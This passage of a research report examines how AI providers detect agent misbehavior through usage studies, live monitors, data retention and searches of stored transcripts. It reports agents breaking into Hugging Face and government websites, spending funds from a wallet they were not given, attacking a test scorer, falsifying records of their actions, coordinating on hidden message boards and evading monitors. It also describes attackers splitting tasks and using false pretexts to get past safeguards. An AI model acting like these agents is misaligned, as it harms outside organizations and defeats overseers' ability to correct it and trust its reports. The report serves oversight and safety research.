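METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had already examined this question using a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and a model judge that METR had checked against 34 known completion times. The pilot gave METR a vastly larger sample, but METR could not open individual sessions to see what had happened in them. The pilot's early results suggest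 that newer models do save more time, but METR had not published its full analysis as of early December 2026.

Stanford's researchers studied how people share work with Claude and where the collaboration breaks down. They found over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. The Oxford group is studying how users' feelings relate to Claude's behavior, such as whether it is warm or refuses a request. Both studies concern Claude's behavior, but neither looks for actions that nobody asked for. As far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody outside the company has yet used this access to search for agent misbehavior.

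Researchers could run such a search, but the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent takes a particular unrequested action in one session in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 sessions would contain about 25 cases, and a judge with a recall of 0.8 would flag 20 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 250 harmless sessions. The researchers would receive a count of about 270 but could not open the sessions to see which flags were correct. Anthropic's staff could investigate further if its policies allowed them to read the flagged sessions.

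The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report problems that aren't there. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Cluster descriptions can then exaggerate it, so that ordinary agreement with a user is labeled "uncritical sycophancy". The company recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to count how often something happens. It also notes that the accuracy tests in the original Clio paper covered only topics, not questions about the model's behavior.

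Testing on WildChat missed some of these errors. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing. WildChat would be a particularly poor test set for a study of agents, since it consists of chatbot conversations rather than long sessions with files and tools.

### Rare events and minimum cluster sizes

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single extreme case. Even in a very large sample, a deletion that occurs once per million sessions will be one sentence among the summaries of ordinary work.

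The research version also deliberately removes small clusters. Anthropic has not published its exact minimums, but Annamalai and colleagues inferred from details in the original paper that a cluster needs about 50 conversations. The table uses that number to show how common a behavior would have to be for a sample to contain enough cases, assuming Claude described each one correctly.

| Conversations in the sample | Expected cases at one per million | Rate needed to expect 50 cases |
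|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 200,000 |

In a sample the size of those in the pilot, a behavior would have to be 200 times as common as the file deletions to appear 50 times on average. Even then, the 50 cases might not form a cluster. Anthropic notes that small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one behavior across several clusters. The system also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a rare behavior can end up in a group with a vague label. A cluster must also include enough separate accounts, so a fault that occurs hundreds of times at one company would still be left out. For this reason, the autonomy study left out tasks that only a few customers performed.

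A reader of the published results can sometimes work out that a rare case exists. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% showed medium, so the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. But the reader would not learn what went wrong in it.

Anthropic addresses the problem by using Clio alongside other methods, and the safety version of Clio does not apply the minimums. This helps Anthropic's staff but not outside researchers, whose access may become more restricted. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. If it doubled a minimum of 50, a behavior would have to be twice as common to meet the new minimum.

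### Who chooses the questions and the results

Critics also object that providers decide what the public learns from these studies. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who co-leads a public project analyzing AI conversations, says of companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". A company could also avoid asking questions with embarrassing answers without anyone outside knowing.

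The pilot partly answers this objection. The three groups chose their own questions and may publish findings unfavorable to Anthropic. By contract, the company could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. METR's question overlapped with the company's research on Claude Code, so its results will provide a partial check on that research. Anthropic also published the clusters the groups received, so others can repeat the later stages of their analysis.

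Anthropic still picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, and had the final say over which data to share. Its staff removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly where the description showed how users had got around safeguards. They also withdrew all results for one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading descriptions. These decisions may have been sensible, but outsiders cannot check them, or the remaining clusters, against the original conversations.

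A pilot this small cannot provide regular outside oversight. Anthropic described it as slow and resource-intensive and was still deciding how far to expand it.

### Attacks on usage summaries

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract private information from Clio's cluster descriptions by planting conversations among those it analyzes. They ran the attack on their own copy of the system, mixing invented medical conversations with 1,000 from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. When the system ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a guess based on the same facts.

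The attack's advantage over guessing shrank as the number of conversations grew. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, guessing alone succeeded 50% of the time. The attack succeeded 63% of the time with 1,000 conversations, 54% with 10,000 and 52% with 100,000. Even at the largest size, where the average was close to guessing, it revealed the disease of two of the 100 targets.

In the same experiments, Clio's auditing model flagged none of the 205 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. It explained its ratings by citing the absence of names and locations, although age, gender and symptoms together were enough to identify the target. This weakens the conclusion of Anthropic's 2024 privacy test that no private information remained, because the test relied on a similar model. *Urania*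 (2025), a system that adds differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what is published), resisted the attack much better at its stricter setting but produced less useful summaries.

Clio's developers questioned how practical the attack would be, but acknowledged the general risk and said they were exploring better filtering and restricted access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argues that an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking, because it publishes those details only after a study. The random sample, taken from a very large volume of traffic, would also have to include the planted conversations. These are substantial obstacles for an outsider, and Annamalai's team did not attack the live system.

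Before releasing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording. This finding led Anthropic to plan higher minimums. The specialists worked from finished clusters, so they could not test the effect of planting conversations beforehand.

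The privacy problem is worse for smaller collections. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that systems like Clio are inherently unsafe when they process only 1,000 or 10,000 conversations. A group of open-weight agent operators might well start with a pool of that size. They could copy Clio's software cheaply, but each person's sessions would be hidden among far fewer sessions from other people.

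## Monitoring customer traffic for misuse and misaligned actions

Usage studies describe sessions weeks or months after they end. Providers also check traffic as it arrives, so they can refuse a request, stop a session or close an account. They built most of these checks to catch misuse. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also run a live monitor that looks for misbehavior in some customers' agent sessions.

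### How providers look for misuse

The first check is usually a classifier, a model that rates how risky each request is. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process for GPT-5 and later models. If the classifier repeatedly rates an organization's requests as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. A business with many users can attach an anonymous identifier for each user to its requests, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole business.

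A classifier that reads one request at a time will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. To find such patterns, Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days and analyzes the requests together. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

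Investigators can then ban the accounts and warn the victims. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts with too little detail to analyze. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. The report includes only the most notable cases that Anthropic caught, so it does not measure how common misuse is.

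In one of these cases, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. To notice the theft, a provider would have to compare the account's activity with a record of how the customer normally used it.

These checks also occasionally flag legitimate security research, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that a warning had not identified the prompt that triggered it. The programmer described the work as normal software development and was unsure how to avoid another warning.

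### An espionage campaign in Anthropic's traffic

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

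The attackers' software split each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate Claude agents. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. A reviewer who opened a single session might therefore have seen what looked like an ordinary security test.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. By combining records, they found that the same group was targeting many organizations at once and resuming its work across sessions over several days. A single session could not have revealed the number of targets or all the accounts involved. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at a rate of several operations per second, far too fast for people to have typed them.

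Even so, Anthropic detected the campaign only after some intrusions had begun, and it could see only the attackers' use of Claude. Their own software kept track of the overall operation and combined the results. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators would have needed evidence from the victims' networks or the attackers' computers.

A campaign like this leaves connected records because the same people keep returning for the same purpose. Records of accidental misbehavior are often unconnected. If ten agents delete files for ten unrelated customers, the sessions share neither an account nor a goal, so the provider has to recognize the deletions themselves or some sign that they harmed the user.

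### Finding misbehavior from users' reactions

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find misaligned behavior. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had model judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's sentiment worsened. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change, and grouped their diagnoses by theme without starting from a list of expected faults. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

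In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but it was unclear whether they meant certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup, and the user came back to say it had deleted all their data. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that feedback. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

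A doubled rate helps a provider decide where to look first, but most violations could still be in other conversations. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates. If, for example, sentiment worsened in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, a provider that read all the conversations with worsening sentiment would find just under 10% of all violations, and 98% of the conversations it read would contain none.

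More capable judges did better when Sheahan tested them on a mix of real conversations and ones from people deliberately probing the models. GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's older o3, which outperformed the still older o1. The stronger judges' severity ratings were closer to those of human experts, and they had higher F1 scores, which combine recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). Precision would be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains a smaller share of problems than the test set.

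The judges also detected known differences between models without being told which faults to expect. For example, they noted that GPT-5's tone is less conversational than GPT-4o's. This suggests they can find common changes in behavior, though not necessarily rare ones.

The method is poorly suited to agents that work alone, because someone who leaves an agent running overnight may react only to its closing message. The programmer with the faulty invoices would probably thank the agent after reading that all tests had passed, so a search for worsening sentiment would miss the session. If the agent had instead reported that the refund test still failed, the programmer might have been annoyed, and the search might have selected a session in which the agent did nothing wrong. A complaint in a new session a week later would help only if the provider could connect it to the original session.

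### OpenAI's monitor for agent actions

With Astra, its most capable family of models, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors customers' unattended agents. It did so after agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had compromised another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior and can stop the work automatically. The system is based on one OpenAI uses internally, which, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alerts staff who can stop a job.

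According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Deleting the only copy of an experiment to free disk space clearly fits that description, but skipping a failing test may not, because it is a small edit that the programmer can reverse once they know about it.

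Coverage for customers who connect their own software to the model depends on how that software sends its requests. OpenAI has an older interface, Chat Completions, and another called the Responses API.

| Type of request | Does the monitor check it? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a supported way of continuing the conversation | Yes | Yes |
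| Responses API, without one | Yes | No, but it can send an alert |
| Chat Completions | No | No |

To stop an agent, OpenAI has to recognize the agent's next request as part of the same conversation. It can do this when the customer's software preserves the model's reasoning between calls, keeps a WebSocket connection open, or uses OpenAI's tool for condensing a long history. Without any of these, the monitor can flag a request but cannot automatically block the next one.

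OpenAI's descriptions of the coverage are inconsistent. *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, refers to monitoring "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. But *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* excludes Chat Completions and mentions only those Responses API requests that use one of the three mechanisms. According to the same article, the system covers only Astra models. Operators therefore can't assume that the monitor covers every agent that uses an OpenAI model.

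The effect of a flag depends on the product. In ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, OpenAI may pause the work and show the user its findings. If the user decides the agent acted correctly, they can sometimes let it continue with the monitor still on. In the API, OpenAI returns an error and the conversation cannot resume. OpenAI advises the operator to stop further actions, save the records and have someone compare the agent's work with what the user intended.

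Operators can also receive alerts through a webhook, an address on their own server to which OpenAI sends notices. Each notice contains only an identification number, which the operator's software uses to retrieve the alert. The alert identifies the affected request and may include a category of concern, but it contains no transcript, so the operator has to match it to their own records to see what happened. Operators must set up API alerts separately for each project, and OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete history.

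The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. If the monitor takes 20 seconds to decide and the agent issues a command every five seconds, the agent could issue about four more commands before it is stopped. Deleting a directory can take less than a second, and stopping the conversation afterwards will not restore the files. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, not that the agent stopped.

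A check before each action can prevent that kind of damage, although it adds a delay. OpenAI uses one for its always-on agents, called dots, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI also advises customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call, and to refuse the call if the review system is unavailable. Someone running an open-weight model could add the same kind of check to the harness, because the check does not depend on records from other operators.

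### How well the monitor works

OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but its documentation gives neither the monitor's recall nor its false-positive rate. The company expected some wrongly interrupted tasks to have no obvious connection to cybersecurity and some to be long-running agent jobs.

The monitor also relies partly on reasoning that may not reveal what the model is doing. According to OpenAI's September overview, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Finding no misbehavior is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred when the reasoning reveals less, though these tests don't show that Astra evades monitors during ordinary work.

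That makes one of OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but some of the drop could also be because its reasoning gave the monitor less to find. Another test supports the first explanation. OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible security tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

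Outside assessors may provide better evidence. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

### Zero data retention

A provider can check a request while processing it and then discard the contents. OpenAI's monitor can therefore stop an agent even when the customer has zero data retention, although the user gets no detailed explanation and cannot resume the conversation. The greater loss is that if another customer later reports a similar deletion by an agent, OpenAI has no transcript of the first case to compare with it.

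Zero data retention also makes it harder to connect sessions. When OpenAI published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* on August 19, 2026, its checks for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. The company was testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The records stay in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff cannot read them.

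Anthropic initially responded to the same problem by requiring records to be stored for at least 30 days by default for a group of its most capable models, called Covered Models. The requirement has applied since June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the group has included Claude Fable 5.2 since November 9. Other Claude models stay under customers' existing terms. Many companies in regulated industries objected, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the plan on September 1. While Anthropic introduces the system, it is offering eligible customers temporary zero data retention for internal business applications.

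The table gives the main terms for business customers as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and outputs | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard API terms | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI can review the stored content |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI keeps no copy | OpenAI can act on the flag but has no content to review |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | OpenAI receives the type and severity of the risk; the customer receives the full alert |
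| Anthropic, Covered Models by default | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers can read flagged content |
| Anthropic, temporary zero data retention | Anthropic keeps no copy | Live checks still apply, but Anthropic has no content to review |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer investigates |

OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may review content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can also require a customer to accept encrypted storage on OpenAI's servers. Staff may review the stored content only if the law requires it.

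Customer-held records preserve some of the benefits of pooling. If an attacker spreads work across several accounts at one bank, automated systems can still link the accounts. But if agents deleted files at ten different banks, OpenAI might receive ten signals of the same type through Private Safety Processing and still be unable to open the transcripts to see that disk space had run out before each deletion. The banks would have to share their findings to reveal that pattern.

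An accidental deletion might not produce a signal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions autonomous misbehavior as a concern, but its examples of what the system monitors for are attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.

### Cloud resale, opt-outs and events outside the model

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also applies when customers reach its Covered Models through a cloud company, but that company may keep the transcripts. They stay in Amazon's cloud for Amazon Bedrock customers and in Google's cloud for customers of Google's agent platform. Anthropic handles the transcripts itself for Claude Platform on AWS, so two customers who buy Claude through Amazon may have their transcripts held by different companies. OpenAI's documentation for its misalignment monitor covers ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's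 own API, and does not extend the system to models that other companies resell.

Research can leave out users who opt out of having their data used to improve models, even though those users are still subject to misuse checks. Sheahan searched only conversations from people whose settings allowed their data to be used this way. Under its terms for API customers, OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, but by default it still keeps logs to detect abuse. A study of unexpected behavior could therefore miss a business's agents even though OpenAI has recent records of their sessions.

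Some of an agent's steps never pass through the model. For example, an agent can send data to an outside tool whose operator has its own rules for storing it. If a programmer asks Claude to write a cleanup script and then has a local open-weight agent run it, Anthropic may have a record of the script but not of the files the script deleted.

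## Incidents found when providers searched their own records

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI searched their stored transcripts for agents that had broken into or interfered with other organizations' systems. Both found cases that nobody had noticed when the sessions ran, including one that was about seven months old. These searches are a rare public test of how well centrally stored records can be used to detect agent misbehavior. However, most of the cases came from the companies' own training and evaluation runs, and few if any came from customers' sessions.

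Searching its own runs is in some ways too easy a test for a developer, because it has complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and no customer contract prevents its staff from reading them. The test is also harder in one respect, because there was no user waiting for the result who might have complained. The models were more likely to misbehave than an agent fixing an invoice program, since many of them were attempting very hard tasks without the safeguards that apply to customers.

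The discoveries are also weak evidence for keeping weights closed, because every developer can record its own training and testing, whether or not it later publishes the weights. Moonshot could search the runs that produced Kimi K3.1 Pro just as Anthropic searched the runs that produced Claude. The difference begins after release, when a provider keeps receiving transcripts and the developer of a downloaded model doesn't.

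### Anthropic's two scans

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment in September. All four tests came from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

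The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The missed set contained the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems.

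Anthropic had the January transcript all along but left it out of the search. In the detection formula, the problem was therefore the visible share, s, not the judge's recall, r.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, agents that had worked for other agents, and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

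The four incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target in four runs of one test.

| Transcripts | Number | Incidents | Runs involved | Incidents per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 141,000 | 3 | 6 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider scan | 481 million | 4 | 7 | 1 in 120 million |
| Part of the wider scan that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 4 | 7 | 1 in 2.3 million |

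The proportion of transcripts with an incident was about 2,600 times lower in the wider scan than in the first, mainly because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. About 98% of those added transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The first scan concentrated on tests in which Claude was told to break into a system and ran without the usual safeguards. Neither group resembles customers' sessions, so these proportions don't measure how often incidents happen in ordinary use. Anthropic believes the behavior is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

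The scans also looked for only one kind of misbehavior, intrusions into outside systems. If an agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment on its own machine, or skipped a failing test, the transcript might have contained no web address and never reached the second stage. The wider scan is therefore good evidence about intrusions but almost no evidence about how often agents do unrequested things within their own working environment.

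The scan found all four known incidents again, but this is only a modest check on its recall. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, assuming independent detections. The check is also weaker because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

### Replaying the incidents

The transcripts also let Anthropic investigate why the models acted as they did. Its researchers restarted each model from points partway through its session, changed some of the evidence it saw, and compared its next actions.

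The results helped change Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original session after realizing that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

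These experiments needed the transcript and a working copy of the model. Someone with an open-weight model could run them too, even after the developer had moved on to a newer version, but would still need to find a session worth replaying.

Anthropic also tried several monitors on the old transcripts. One that reads stored reasoning caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because a monitor can accept a model's mistaken account of its situation. Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviors reliably. But monitors that catch known incidents may do worse on kinds of misbehavior their designers have never seen.

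### OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began reviewing its models' past activity. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the review covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses roughly 7,000 high-end AI chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems flag possible incidents, and human investigators examine the evidence.

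A month at that rate would cost more than $15 million. At the estimated price of a Clio study, $500,000 would pay for about a billion conversations. The tasks are very different, since OpenAI is looking for individual incidents in what may be much longer records, but the comparison shows how much more a search can cost when every case matters.

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, a figure Reuters also reported in *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent hacked the organization, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. The company is sending the notices in stages, and *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it began with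 cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed someone's website. The total therefore depends partly on how far the review has progressed.

OpenAI began publishing individual cases in September under a voluntary disclosure framework. It acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders reported one case, in which agents exchanged messages on a German wiki, before OpenAI did.

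The first six published cases differ in how much information they include about frequency. During one training run, a model wrote notes encouraging its future self to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI counted 27 instances. In another case, a model invented a browser citation, which OpenAI said had happened several times since October 2025, without giving an exact figure. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate even from the count of 27 without knowing how many sessions OpenAI searched. They also cannot tell from a voluntary list how many cases the company left out.

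### The delay between event and discovery

The list had grown to 19 cases by October 16. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent bypassed access controls on an unnamed government's statistics website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the funds to complete a task.

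Two further cases, both in June, involved Australian government websites. An agent researching spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance program. Agents also accessed non-public data on past bushfires through a New South Wales website. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) cites the Guardian's explanation that OpenAI disclosed the bushfire case later because it had so much data to review.

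The table compares these cases with the January incident at Anthropic and the Hugging Face intrusion. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | September |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | June | By September | September, to Australian authorities |
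| OpenAI agents access New South Wales bushfire data | June | September 29 | October 2 |
| OpenAI agent downloads hospital data | June | August or September | Mid-October |
| OpenAI model spends funds from a cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |

OpenAI found its most recent published case much faster. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found, and the case was on the public list by October 16. OpenAI had said that it was extending its misalignment monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, which may have helped. But this case doesn't establish that delays have become shorter, because any October incidents that take months to discover could not have been on a list published in mid-October.

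The hospital case also shows that a model judge can read a session without raising an effective alarm. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect at the time, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. A grader that mainly checks answers can reward an agent for reaching a correct answer by unacceptable means.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion first

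Hugging Face was the first to identify the intrusion into its systems but did not initially know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in its own systems weeks before the attack but had not understood them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board to communicate with others, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same account of both warnings.

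Another alert came on July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage. This time responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and removed the agents' access. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another part of the company had seen it in May. Tests resumed on July 7, and the agents soon built a new board.

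The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alert pointed OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own research systems that had no apparent connection to the breach.

Investigators made the connection on July 20 by comparing evidence from both companies. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords or access keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role the next day.

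OpenAI's records contained early evidence of the agents' behavior. Hugging Face could detect the attack without agent transcripts because its own records contained evidence of the damage. If the agents had been running on an unknown operator's machine, Hugging Face might still have found the intrusion and followed the server's name, but explaining it would have depended on what the operator had kept and was willing to share.

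OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used its findings from the incident to improve its monitor's recall for the behaviors involved. It then searched earlier training runs and found that forbidden communication and complex forms of cheating had increased during a run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

Comparing sessions also showed OpenAI that apparently impossible tasks were a common factor among many of the agents and a major contributor to the problem. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Someone reading a single transcript might have concluded that the agent was just unusually stubborn.

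OpenAI believes the safeguards it uses for customers would have identified the activity as unsafe. The company ran the test without them to measure the models' full abilities.

### What outside investigators learned from the transcripts

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

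These records showed that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents coordinated the work of others. In a random sample of 30 sessions, nine agents had at some point received an assignment that began with the same coordinator.

The transcripts also helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to make the test's automated scorer pass them, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's summary gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. Evidence from Hugging Face's servers could show what the agents had taken, but probably not why they took it. The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them knew the attack was outside their assigned task.

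The agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and they succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts examined. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but a provider still cannot assume that a transcript is accurate just because it is stored on the provider's own servers.

The investigators' account also improved as OpenAI gave them more access. On the second visit, OpenAI staff clarified how they had assembled the data. On the third, they supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts after the investigators reported gaps, though this final set still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The transcripts were too numerous and long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI provided the computing credits the team used, worth about $400,000.

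The investigation was independent, but OpenAI helped set its limits. It mostly covered July 7 to 13 and did not examine OpenAI's response, so it could not establish why staff had failed to act on the earlier warnings. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues report that, apart from redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and editing decisions.

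### METR's assessment of Anthropic's monitoring

Individual incidents reveal particular failures but can't show how well a company's monitoring works overall. METR considered that question in its review of the risk report Anthropic published in August.

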